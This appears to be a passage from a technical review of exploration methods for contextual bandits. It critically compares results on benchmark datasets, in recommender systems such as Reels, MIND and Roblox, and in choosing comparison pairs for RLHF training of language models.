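Some conversions use other rewards. In the Mushroom problem that Riquelme and colleagues used, the learner decides whether to eat a mushroom. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5, and eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, for an average of −15. Not eating gives 0. This problem requires some exploration, because a learner that stops eating never finds out which mushrooms are safe.

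Regret on converted datasets mostly measures how well the model can classify, because it includes mistakes that no amount of exploration could prevent. In the Adult problem, the learner uses census data to predict which of 14 occupations a person has. Exact linear Thompson sampling made about 32,200 mistakes in 45,222 rounds and was still wrong 67% of the time in the last 500. If it had been that accurate from the start, it would have made about 30,300 mistakes, so about 6% of its regret came from having to learn. On Covertype the figure was about 4%.

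### The 2018 comparison

Riquelme and colleagues tested Thompson sampling with many approximate posteriors on eight real datasets. Every network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and each method ran 50 times, each time with the contexts in a different order. They ran most methods with three groups of settings, because a live learner cannot be tuned on its own problem in advance: one guessed beforehand, one tuned on Mushroom, and one tuned on Statlog, a dataset of readings from space shuttle flights. They ranked more than 50 versions by regret. The table gives mean ranks, where lower is better and choosing uniformly at random ranks 51.

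| Method | Guessed | Tuned on Mushroom | Tuned on Statlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 13.9 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Last-layer method | 22.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 39.8 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

The exact linear posterior ranked best when settings were guessed, although it used no neural network. Its advantage disappeared where rewards were far from linear. On Covertype, its regret was 34% of random choice's, compared with 30% for the last-layer method and 28% for the greedy network. On Statlog, one class is correct about 80% of the time, and a learner can easily settle on it. The last-layer method's regret there was 0.9% of random choice's, and the greedy network's was 2.9%.

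Epsilon-greedy ranked about five places better than greedy choice, but random picks are unlikely to explain the difference. With the guessed settings, ε starts at 0.01 and is multiplied by 0.999 after every round, which gives about ten random picks over the whole run. The version tuned on Mushroom makes fewer than one on average, yet it also ranked about five places above its greedy counterpart. The two networks with guessed settings also differed in training, since the greedy one used 100 batches per training session and the epsilon-greedy one used 20. A difference of five ranks can therefore arise without any difference in exploration, and with two of the three groups of settings, the last-layer method led epsilon-greedy by less than that.

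### Rare rewards

The differences between methods were much clearer on the wheel bandit, where the large rewards lie in a thin outer ring. The table again gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. The last column repeats the test at δ = 0.95 with the settings tuned on Statlog.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95, tuned on Statlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 1.6 | 10.7 | 57.9 | 81.4 |
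| Last-layer method | 1.1 | 11.4 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.9 | 102.6 | 101.8 | 97.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 5.2 | 85.4 | 101.4 | 67.1 |
| Greedy network | 25.1 | 104.7 | 104.2 | 94.8 |
| Dropout | 43.8 | 108.2 | 104.3 | 102.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 8.4 | 102.4 | 102.9 | 89.3 |

At δ = 0.99, a learner that always took the safe action would score about 104, so five of the seven methods gained almost nothing from the large rewards. At δ = 0.95, the last-layer method had about a ninth of the greedy network's regret. Training ten bootstrapped networks hardly helped, and Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks' predictions mostly agreed and that the method kept choosing the safe action.

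One likely reason a linear model does so well on a problem with a ring is that it is more uncertain at the edge of the data, where the ring lies, than near the centre. This would work against linear methods if the large rewards were in a small region at the centre instead.

The last column shows how much tuning can matter. The settings tuned on Statlog gave the last-layer method its best mean rank on the real datasets, but tripled its regret on the wheel bandit. The exact linear posterior's regret rose from 11% to 81%. Tuning a method on a problem that needs little exploration may remove the exploration that another problem needs.

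### Half-trained uncertainty

Variational inference did badly even on ordinary datasets, which Riquelme and colleagues attribute to incomplete training. Supervised training can run until the mean and standard deviation of every weight have settled, but a bandit learner has to act long before then.

Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 after 1,000 trials each. The exact posterior standard deviations are about 0.015, and Thompson sampling practically never takes the worse arm. If the standard deviations have fallen only to 0.3 during training, the learner takes the worse arm in 32% of rounds, even though its estimates of the averages are correct. If the standard deviations start too small, the learner behaves greedily from the beginning.

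Riquelme and colleagues used linear models to separate the effect of incomplete training from that of the mean-field approximation, because the best mean-field posterior for a linear model has an exact formula. They compared this exact solution with a mean-field posterior learned by gradient descent. Longer training lowered the learned version's regret, but never to the level of the exact solution. The amount of training affected regret far more than the choice between the mean-field solution and the full posterior.

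This is good evidence that unfinished training hurts performance, but it doesn't show that the learned version always does worse than the mean-field formula. With a lower assumed noise level and very long training sessions early in the run, the learned version had slightly lower regret than the formula on Statlog (2,612 compared with 2,806). Because the noise level also changed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

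The last-layer method is less exposed to the problem. Its network may also be half-trained, but the regression on the network's features is exact after every reward. The researchers suspected that separating the regression from the network's training explains the method's good results, but said the idea needed further study.

### More than 500 datasets

The Bake-off, by Bietti and colleagues, compared methods on many more datasets but used only linear models. The learners updated these models by a gradient step after each round, as many production systems do. The methods included greedy choice, epsilon-greedy, a bootstrap version of Thompson sampling, and two more elaborate methods, RegCB and Cover.

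RegCB extends upper confidence bounds to any model that can be fitted by regression. It considers all functions in the class whose total squared error on past data is within some margin β of the lowest. An action's score is the highest reward that any of these functions predicts for it. For a single arm with average reward $\bar r$ after $n$ trials, predicting $m$ instead of $\bar r$ raises the total squared error by $n(m-\bar r)^2$, so the score is

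$$\bar r+\sqrt{\beta/n}.$$

This has the same form as UCB1's score, and for linear models the method includes LinUCB as a special case. With other models, the learner can search for the bound by adding an imaginary observation with a high reward and increasing its weight until the model no longer fits the real data well enough.

Cover trains several policies one after another, giving each a bonus for actions that the earlier policies rarely choose, and then follows one of them at random. It does not estimate the uncertainty of predictions. The original version also spreads a little probability over all actions, a step that Cover-NU ("no uniform") leaves out.

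RegCB did best overall, with greedy choice a close second and Cover-NU third. On the datasets with five or more actions, greedy choice often beat methods that explored deliberately. But on some of these datasets, greedy choice and RegCB explored too little, and Cover-NU did much better. RegCB may have failed where the linear model was wrong, because its confidence bounds are unreliable in that case.

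Cover and epsilon-greedy rely less on the model being right, but Bietti and colleagues found that the more robust methods tended to explore too much and lost a lot of reward on easy datasets. This may be partly because such methods can weight each record by the inverse of the probability of the action taken. A few random picks can then dominate the fit, as they dominated the estimates from the customer-support bot's logs.

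Greedy choice can also benefit by accident from the way losses are coded. The software minimises losses, and a linear model with weights of zero predicts a loss of 0 for every untried action. If a correct choice has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, every untried action looks perfect, and the greedy learner tries others whenever one fails. If the losses are −1 and 0, every untried action looks as bad as a wrong choice, and the learner may keep choosing the first action that succeeds. Bietti and colleagues tested both codings, so a designer who adopts greedy choice because of their results needs to check which coding the system uses.

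The datasets also favoured greedy choice because shuffled examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and real datasets usually contain varied examples. The theory of covariate diversity predicts that a greedy learner will succeed under similar conditions. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out contexts and rewards that change over time.

### Feel-good Thompson sampling

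The most recent of the three comparisons concerns a method that explores more than Thompson sampling. Feel-good Thompson sampling, which Tong Zhang proposed in 2022, makes optimistic reward models more probable. If $f_\theta$ is the reward function with parameters θ and $p_0$ is the prior, the learner draws θ with a probability proportional to

$$p_0(\theta)\exp\Bigl(-\eta\sum_s\bigl(f_\theta(x_s,a_s)-r_s\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_s\min\bigl\{b,\;\max_a f_\theta(x_s,a)\bigr\}\Bigr).$$

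The first sum is the usual penalty for fitting past rewards badly, weighted by η. The second is the feel-good bonus, which gives more weight to models under which some action would have given a high reward in each past context, up to a cap of $b$. With exact posteriors and a suitable λ, the method has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ in linear problems, without the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the bound for ordinary Thompson sampling.

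A simple example has two arms without context, a flat prior, η = 1 and a cap too high to have any effect. The first arm has an average reward of 0.6 over 990 trials, and the second has 0.5 over 10. Ordinary Thompson sampling would choose the second arm next with probability 33%. With λ = 0.01, the probability rises to 86%, because the second arm could still be much better than its average over 10 trials.

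The bonus grows with the number of rounds, so with a constant λ its effect never fades. If the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.5, the learner keeps choosing the worse arm in about 2% of rounds at λ = 0.01 and about 40% at λ = 0.5. A longer run therefore needs a smaller λ.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) tests the method with several approximate samplers, including Langevin sampling. On a synthetic linear problem with 20 weights, five actions and 10,000 rounds, Langevin sampling without the feel-good bonus had an average regret of 63. The bonus reduced this to 51 at λ = 0.1 but increased it to 236 at λ = 0.5 and 613 at λ = 1. The improvement at λ = 0.1 is uncertain because the standard deviations between runs were 10 without the bonus and 16 with it. The abstract's claim that the bonus generally helps in linear problems is true at best for small values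 of λ.

### Epsilon-greedy at both extremes

On the same linear problem, LinUCB had a regret of 73 and epsilon-greedy had about 19,900. With ε = 0.01, epsilon-greedy makes about 100 random picks in 10,000 rounds, so nearly all of its regret must have come from its greedy choices. This is surprising because the contexts were Gaussian and centred on zero, and such varied contexts usually help a greedy linear learner.

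Anand and Liaw do not discuss the cause, but their description of the method suggests one. They write that epsilon-greedy updates either a linear model or a table of estimates. A table with one average per action would ignore the context, and because every action in this problem has an average reward of zero over all contexts, it would do no better than random choice. If they used such a table, the result shows the value of using the context and provides no evidence about exploration.

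In the tests on real data, every method trained a network for 100 gradient steps per round. The table gives average regret over five runs, followed by the standard deviation. Covertype had 15,000 rounds and the other datasets had 10,000. The version of NeuralUCB that the paper describes computes its bonus from the last layer only.

| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with feel-good bonus | Epsilon-greedy | NeuralUCB |
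|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 ± 37 | 3,505 ± 2,258 | 2,658 ± 363 | 2,444 ± 160 |
| Covertype | 7,594 ± 892 | 7,568 ± 455 | 4,629 ± 132 | 4,798 ± 102 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 ± 41 | 2,198 ± 168 | 2,005 ± 54 | 2,112 ± 17 |
| MNIST | 1,706 ± 554 | 2,882 ± 1,495 | 1,905 ± 379 | 1,719 ± 272 |
| Mushroom | 351 ± 54 | 435 ± 120 | 154 ± 34 | 214 ± 127 |
| Shuttle | 210 ± 49 | 214 ± 52 | 372 ± 426 | 2,981 ± 4,226 |

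Epsilon-greedy had the lowest regret on Covertype, Magic Telescope and Mushroom. Its lead over Langevin sampling on Covertype is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over NeuralUCB on Mushroom is only about one standard error, which is too small to tell from five runs which method is better.

The methods also fail in very different ways that the averages don't show. On Shuttle, NeuralUCB's standard deviation is larger than its mean, so it must have done very badly in some runs and well in others. Anand and Liaw acknowledge that results varied greatly with the random seed and the training settings, which they tuned only modestly.

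Two explanations have been proposed for the weakness of the feel-good bonus with neural networks. The first is that training by gradient descent already adds randomness, so further exploration may be unnecessary. The second is that the approximate posterior is inaccurate, and a bonus for optimism can push the sampler towards models that fit the data badly. Both are plausible, but the experiments do not test them separately.

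### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the problems are sorted by how much exploration they need. On the wheel bandit, methods with good uncertainty estimates beat greedy choice by a factor of nine. On Covertype, a greedy network did better than the last-layer method in 2018, and an epsilon-greedy network did slightly better than NeuralUCB in 2025. A learner that picks one of Covertype's seven forest types at random is right about once in seven tries, so it soon has successes to learn from. A learner choosing at random in the wheel bandit at δ = 0.95 would find a large reward only about once in 50 tries.

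The Mushroom dataset lies in between. Exploration clearly mattered there, but a simple rule provided most of the benefit. For linear models in the 2018 comparison, greedy choice had 14.3% of the regret of random choice. Choosing at random in 1% of rounds reduced this to 3.4%, close to the 2.4% achieved with the exact posterior.

The 2026 results for TabPFN and Rich-BLL fit this pattern. Bootstrapping helped modestly at best on converted datasets, while better estimates of last-layer uncertainty at least halved regret on the wheel bandit.

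The comparisons also differ in ways unrelated to exploration. Bietti and colleagues' linear models couldn't benefit from learned features, while in the other two studies a method's score depended heavily on how well its network was trained. Even results on the same dataset may not be comparable. Learners on Adult were wrong about 70% of the time in the 2018 study but only about 25% of the time in the 2025 study, apparently because the later study used the dataset's usual task, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. About three quarters of the people in the dataset don't, so always predicting "no" would do about as well as the best methods in the table.

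### What a decisive benchmark would need

A fair test of exploration would use the same reward model for every method, as in the experiment with distorted posteriors proposed above. It would also include a learner that sees the rewards of all actions after each round. The difference between the greedy learner's regret and that learner's is the regret due to missing feedback, and roughly the most that better exploration could eliminate. If the difference is close to zero, the problem is unsuitable for comparing exploration methods. Bietti and colleagues did part of this when they compared bandit methods with supervised learning on the same datasets.

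Benchmark problems should range from needing no exploration to needing a lot, with a parameter that sets the amount, as δ does in the wheel bandit. But the wheel bandit has only two features and almost no reward noise, and its rare region lies where linear models are most uncertain anyway. A better family of problems would have many features, rare regions in different places, and rewards as noisy as clicks. Noise matters because most converted datasets have deterministic rewards, so a method that mistakes reward noise for epistemic uncertainty loses little reward on them.

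Each method should get the same amount of tuning, on problems that are separate from the test problems but include some where exploration helps. Otherwise tuning will favour methods and settings that explore too little, as happened with the settings tuned on Statlog.

A benchmark needs enough runs to detect rare failures. If a method gets stuck in 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance that none of five runs will get stuck, but only an 8% chance that none of 50 will. Researchers should report how often each method gets stuck as well as its average regret, because a company usually deploys a learner only once.

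## Results in recommendation and in training language models

Most benchmarks have a fixed set of actions, so a learner can stop exploring once it has found the good ones. A recommendation platform receives new videos, articles or products all day and has no record of how users react to them. Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences can generate as many responses as they like, but they have to pay people to compare them. Researchers have tested in both settings whether uncertainty estimates for large networks are worth the extra computation.

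### New items and rare clicks

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 1% of recommendations on Reels, Facebook's short-video service, lead to a like. If a new video has a like rate of 2%, twice the average, there is a 13% chance that none of its first 100 viewers likes it. A learner that judged each video only by its own record would then drop it. A neural model can also use features such as the video's topic, but a greedy learner can still get stuck on a prediction that is too low.

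Exploration can be worthwhile here because a test reaches few people compared with the possible audience. If an average video has a like rate of 1%, showing 1,000 people a new video instead loses at most about ten likes. If the new video turns out to have a like rate of 2%, showing it to the next million people gains 10,000 more likes than an average video would. Even if only one new video in 100 is this good, testing all 100 loses at most about 1,000 likes, a tenth of that gain.

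### Replayed logs

*Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* introduced Epistemic Neural Recommendation (ENR) in 2023. ENR converts the user's and item's features into two vectors of equal length and multiplies them entry by entry. It then feeds both vectors and their product to a base network and an epinet, a small add-on network used for Thompson sampling. An ordinary epinet takes only the last hidden layer as input, which may have lost information about how user and item features interact.

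The main test used MIND, a log from Microsoft's news service. For each visit, the log lists the articles that the site displayed together and which ones the reader clicked. In each of 375,000 rounds, the learner picked one of these articles and received the recorded response, a click or no click. The clicks came from real readers, but the learner's choices were simulated and limited to articles that Microsoft's system had already selected.

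All the click-through rates in the table except ENR's were measured with the same base network. The last column gives the number of rounds each method needed to reach a click-through rate of 20% with the network that suited it best.

| Method | Click-through rate | Rounds to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 18.1% | not reached |
| Epsilon-greedy | 18.2% | not reached |
| NeuralUCB, last layer only | 20.3% | 277,000 |
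| Neural Thompson Sampling, last layer only | 20.7% | 184,000 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 20.9% | 142,000 |
| Epinet | 21.9% | 145,000 |
| ENR | 22.8% | 62,000 |

Every method with an uncertainty estimate beat greedy choice and epsilon-greedy by at least two percentage points, a clearer advantage than on most converted classification datasets. ENR's click-through rate was 9% higher than the ensemble's, and ENR reached a rate of 20% in 56% fewer rounds than the ensemble. But the ordinary epinet needed about as many rounds as the ensemble, so the saving depended on ENR's network design. The experiment did not include a greedy learner with that design, which would have shown how much of the gain came from better predictions alone.

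A second test used KuaiRec, a dataset that records the reactions of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the learner could recommend any video in the collection. ENR took 1,700 rounds to reach an average rating of 2.3, while the ensemble took 2,400. In both tests the networks started untrained. A real platform would first train on its logs, which should reduce the exploration needed.

### One model for all items

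The basic version of LinUCB keeps a separate matrix for each article, which is impractical for a platform with millions of items. Guo and Zhu (2024), in *Uncertainty of Joint Neural Contextual Bandit*, describe a last-layer method from Meta that uses one network and one matrix for all items. An item's score is its predicted reward plus $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the width computed from the last hidden layer.

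Engineers prefer not to change $\alpha$ often, but $\sigma$ shrinks as data accumulate. Guo and Zhu found that it approximately follows

$$\sigma\propto\sqrt{F/N},$$

where $F$ is the number of features in the last layer and $N$ the number of training records. This follows from a property of the linear formula: the squared widths of all the training records add up to at most $F$, so on average they are at most $F/N$.

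In their example, the learner starts with 200,000 records and receives 20,000 more each day. After five days, $\sigma$ falls from 0.09 to about 0.07, which matches their rule. They forecast 0.004 after two months and 0.001 after a year, but the rule gives about 0.034 and 0.015. A company that raised $\alpha$ to offset the forecast decline would make the bonus about eight times too large after two months and 15 times too large after a year.

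The rule also describes only typical items. A new kind of video can have a much larger width than average, and these videos most need exploration. Guo and Zhu checked the rule on logged industrial data about conversions (such as purchases) but did not report whether the bonus improved results for live users.

### Tests on live users

Jeon and colleagues tested an epinet on Reels users for five days, with about 12 million people in each group. They changed one of the sources that suggest new videos (those with fewer than 10,000 impressions). In the treatment group, this source used Thompson sampling with an epinet, and in the control group it chose greedily. A separate ranking system then decided which suggestions users saw.

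The epinet increased impressions for new videos by 17%. Likes per impression also rose, especially for videos that few people had seen, and viewers watched more videos to the end. These results are the most direct evidence that a neural uncertainty estimate can work on a very large platform.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimate caused the gain. The control model scored a video by multiplying a user vector by a video vector, while the treatment model added both a base network with two hidden layers and the epinet. The base network may have improved predictions on its own. Exploration usually lowers immediate reward, so an immediate rise in likes per impression is consistent with this explanation. A control group with the base network but no epinet would have separated the two effects.

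The two groups also shared training data. Both models retrained every hour on a pool that combined data from all sources, and the epinet's recommendations supplied only a tiny part of it. In such a test, only the treatment group receives exploratory recommendations, which may be worse, but the control group's model can also learn from the results. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023), which applies upper confidence bounds to short videos, warns that an ordinary A/B test may therefore be an unfair measure of exploration. Jeon and colleagues believe that little information passed between the groups because the model represented their users differently.

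More recent live tests have focused on the prior. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the gaming platform Roblox chooses thumbnails for games. The method uses no neural network and keeps a separate posterior over each thumbnail's success rate. The usual uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the best existing thumbnail has a well-established rate of 9%, a draw for a new one exceeds it 91% of the time. Data at Roblox arrive three to seven hours late, so the new thumbnail would get most of the traffic for hours, even if it was poor. Thompson sampling usually works well with delayed data, but not when the prior is this inaccurate.

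Zhao and colleagues instead calculate a prior under which the new thumbnail's draw exceeds the best existing one's with a chosen probability, such as 3% or 10%. In a simulation with updates every 10,000 impressions, they added an arm with a 1% success rate to five others, the best of which had a 9% rate. Their best setting produced 8,798 successes, compared with 8,034 for the uniform prior. The uniform prior would give the new arm 91% of the traffic in its first batch and lose about 730 successes, which can explain nearly all of the difference. Forcing the new arm into 3% of rounds for one batch produced 8,762 successes, which is statistically indistinguishable from the new method's result.

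They then ran a 20-day experiment with real users, assigning whole games to groups so the groups would not share data. The share of impressions that led to a sufficiently long play session rose by about 0.2% with either setting. With the 10% setting, the share of impressions that went to thumbnails other than the eventual best fell from 64.1% to 50.6%. However, the existing system also discarded all data on a game's old thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so part of the improvement came from keeping those data. Roblox adopted the 10% setting, partly because game developers could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought their new thumbnails were being neglected.

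A language model can also supply the prior. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live comparison of three priors for recommending comments, especially those with little click history.

### Comparing two responses

Developers often train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

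Collecting these choices is a contextual bandit problem. The prompt $x$ is the context, the action is a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, and the feedback is the rater's choice. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the rater prefers $y$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Choices provide information only about differences in reward, so comparing two responses tells the learner nothing about how either compares with a third.

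Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, count regret for both options shown. In the one-step case, with $y^*$ as the best response, a round adds

$$2r(x,y^*)-r(x,y)-r(x,y').$$

A form of Thompson sampling has a proven regret bound of order $\sqrt T$. But showing a rater the best response twice has zero regret and produces no information, since the rater can only choose at random between identical responses.

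Low regret matters if the raters are customers who want good answers. A developer who pays raters usually cares only about the quality of the final chatbot and the number of labels needed to train it. Showing a poor response during training is then no worse than showing a good one, so the learner can choose pairs of responses purely for the information they provide.

### The Gemma experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Google DeepMind with Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. They gave the reward model an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, which all use the features from the last layer of one large network. Each head consists of a trainable network and a fixed random prior network. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

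For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each head $k$ predicts the probability $p_k$ that a rater would prefer one response to the other. The learner shows the rater the pair with the largest variance between heads:

$$\max_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[p_k(y\succ y'\mid x)\bigr].$$

If all the heads predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero, and every head predicts that a rater's choice would be random. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a rater's choice would show which half is more likely to be right.

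In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was two ways of answering "positive", while the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "neutral". The heads had not seen any labels when these pairs were chosen, so the variance reflected how differently random networks score the two responses. Part of the method's benefit may therefore come from showing raters more varied pairs. Choosing the two most dissimilar responses would be a useful baseline.

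The experiment compared four training methods:

- Offline training collected all choices on responses from the original model, then trained the reward model and the language model once.
- Periodic training started over with the improved model's responses after every 25,600 choices.
- Online training updated both models after every 64 choices and picked two of the 16 responses at random.
- Information-directed exploration also updated both models after every 64 choices, but picked the pair with the highest variance.

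Asghari and colleagues measured how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices as labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000.

### Online updating and uncertainty

The tenfold figure combines the effects of online updating and of choosing pairs by uncertainty. Online updating helps because raters compare responses from the current model rather than an earlier version. It also required a new technique, because models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the language model, a change unrelated to choosing pairs by uncertainty.

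Their online baseline used this constant and the same 16 candidate responses, so comparing it with the full method nearly isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate. The full method also used a larger network for its main reward prediction, but the researchers found that this did not help the other methods. The full method had a higher win rate than the online baseline, which did much better than offline training. However, they plotted these win rates without reporting how many labels the online baseline needed to match offline training. The experiment is therefore evidence that the uncertainty estimate helped, but it does not show how much of the tenfold saving in labels came from it. They report that earlier work on active exploration, which used a narrower range of prompts, found gains of two to five times.

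The raters were simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. It gave each response a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into random choices. Google had trained this simulator on real human choices, and its preferences were more complex than a Gemma model could easily represent. But unlike people, who disagree with one another and get tired, the simulator applied one consistent standard and followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed. The simulator also determined the final win rates, so the experiment could not detect responses that scored well because of its mistakes.

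The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ choices with the formula

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Bigl(\frac na\Bigr)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. From the fitted curves they projected that exploration with a million labels would match offline training with a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as they tested. For the gain to grow from ten to 1,000, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70. The formula also assumes that every method would eventually win all comparisons, while the researchers themselves cite evidence that current RLHF methods improve little with much more data.

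### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Uncertainty can also lead a learner to collect useless comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed methods that favour responses whose reward might be much higher than that of a fixed baseline. As in Wang, Hong and Wang's objective, the learner receives a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

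One of their examples has no prompts and three responses. Response 0 has a reward of 1, and responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 0. If response 0 is the baseline and the learner has not yet shown it to a rater, then based on the learner's data, responses 1 and 2 could be much better than the baseline. An optimistic learner therefore samples both of its responses from these two. Comparing them with each other doesn't show how they compare with response 0, so the learner stays just as optimistic.

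If the first pair is random, it misses response 0 with probability 4/9. If it does, the learner from then on chooses response 0 with probability at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward it considers possible. Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16%, the learner loses at least 1/2 in every round up to round $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$. For $r_{\max}=1$, this is about 11,000 rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and 240 million at $\beta=0.05$.

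Always comparing a new response with one from the fixed reference policy avoids this problem but can make it hard to tell which of two good responses is better. Suppose the two have rewards of 10 and 8, and the reference policy almost always gives a response with a reward of 0. The first loses to the reference response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so the learner needs thousands of labels to find out which is better. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

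As a remedy, Li and Yan draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and measure optimism relative to the previous policy. The comparison then reduces the same uncertainty that led the learner to try the new response, and the baseline improves during training. They prove regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt T$ for the small values of $\beta$ that developers use. Feng and Fu also pair a new policy with an older one.

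The proof covers only a finite list of responses and does not include prompts. One term in the regret bound grows with the square of the number of responses. With 1,000 responses and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about a trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A chatbot can produce far more than 1,000 responses to a prompt, so the result is more useful as a warning about how to choose pairs than as a guarantee.

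The Gemma method avoids the mismatch in the first example because it measures uncertainty about the same comparison it shows the rater. But all 16 candidates come from the current language model. If the model has almost stopped producing the best kind of response, the pairs are unlikely to include it, however uncertain the heads are.

### Engineering costs

Some methods need too much memory at this scale. NeuralUCB's full gradient matrix would take 7.45 terabytes for the MIND network and 745 terabytes for the KuaiRec network. An ensemble of 100 complete Gemma models would have 900 billion parameters, while the 100 heads add fewer than 450 million. Jeon and colleagues ruled out full ensembles on Reels for the same reason.

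Speed matters most when there are many items to score. On KuaiRec, the last-layer version of NeuralUCB took about 1.6 seconds per decision because it computed a gradient for each of the 3,327 videos, whereas ENR took 0.012 seconds. Qi, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-level Hierarchical Neural Contextual Bandits for Online Recommendation*, also identify this computation as an obstacle and propose a two-level method that uses categories such as film genres. ENR's training steps on MIND took about 40% longer than those of an epsilon-greedy network, but only a fifth as long as an ensemble's. The extra training time is acceptable for a platform that already trains a large model every hour if click-through rates rise by even a fraction of the increase seen in replayed logs.

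For language models, the biggest drawback may be the time spent waiting for raters. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and each round must finish before the next can begin. If raters return a batch in an hour, this takes 13 days of continuous work, and if they need a day, it takes ten months. Offline training needs ten times as many labels, but raters can provide them all in parallel. Larger batches would shorten the wait but lose some of the benefit of frequent updates.
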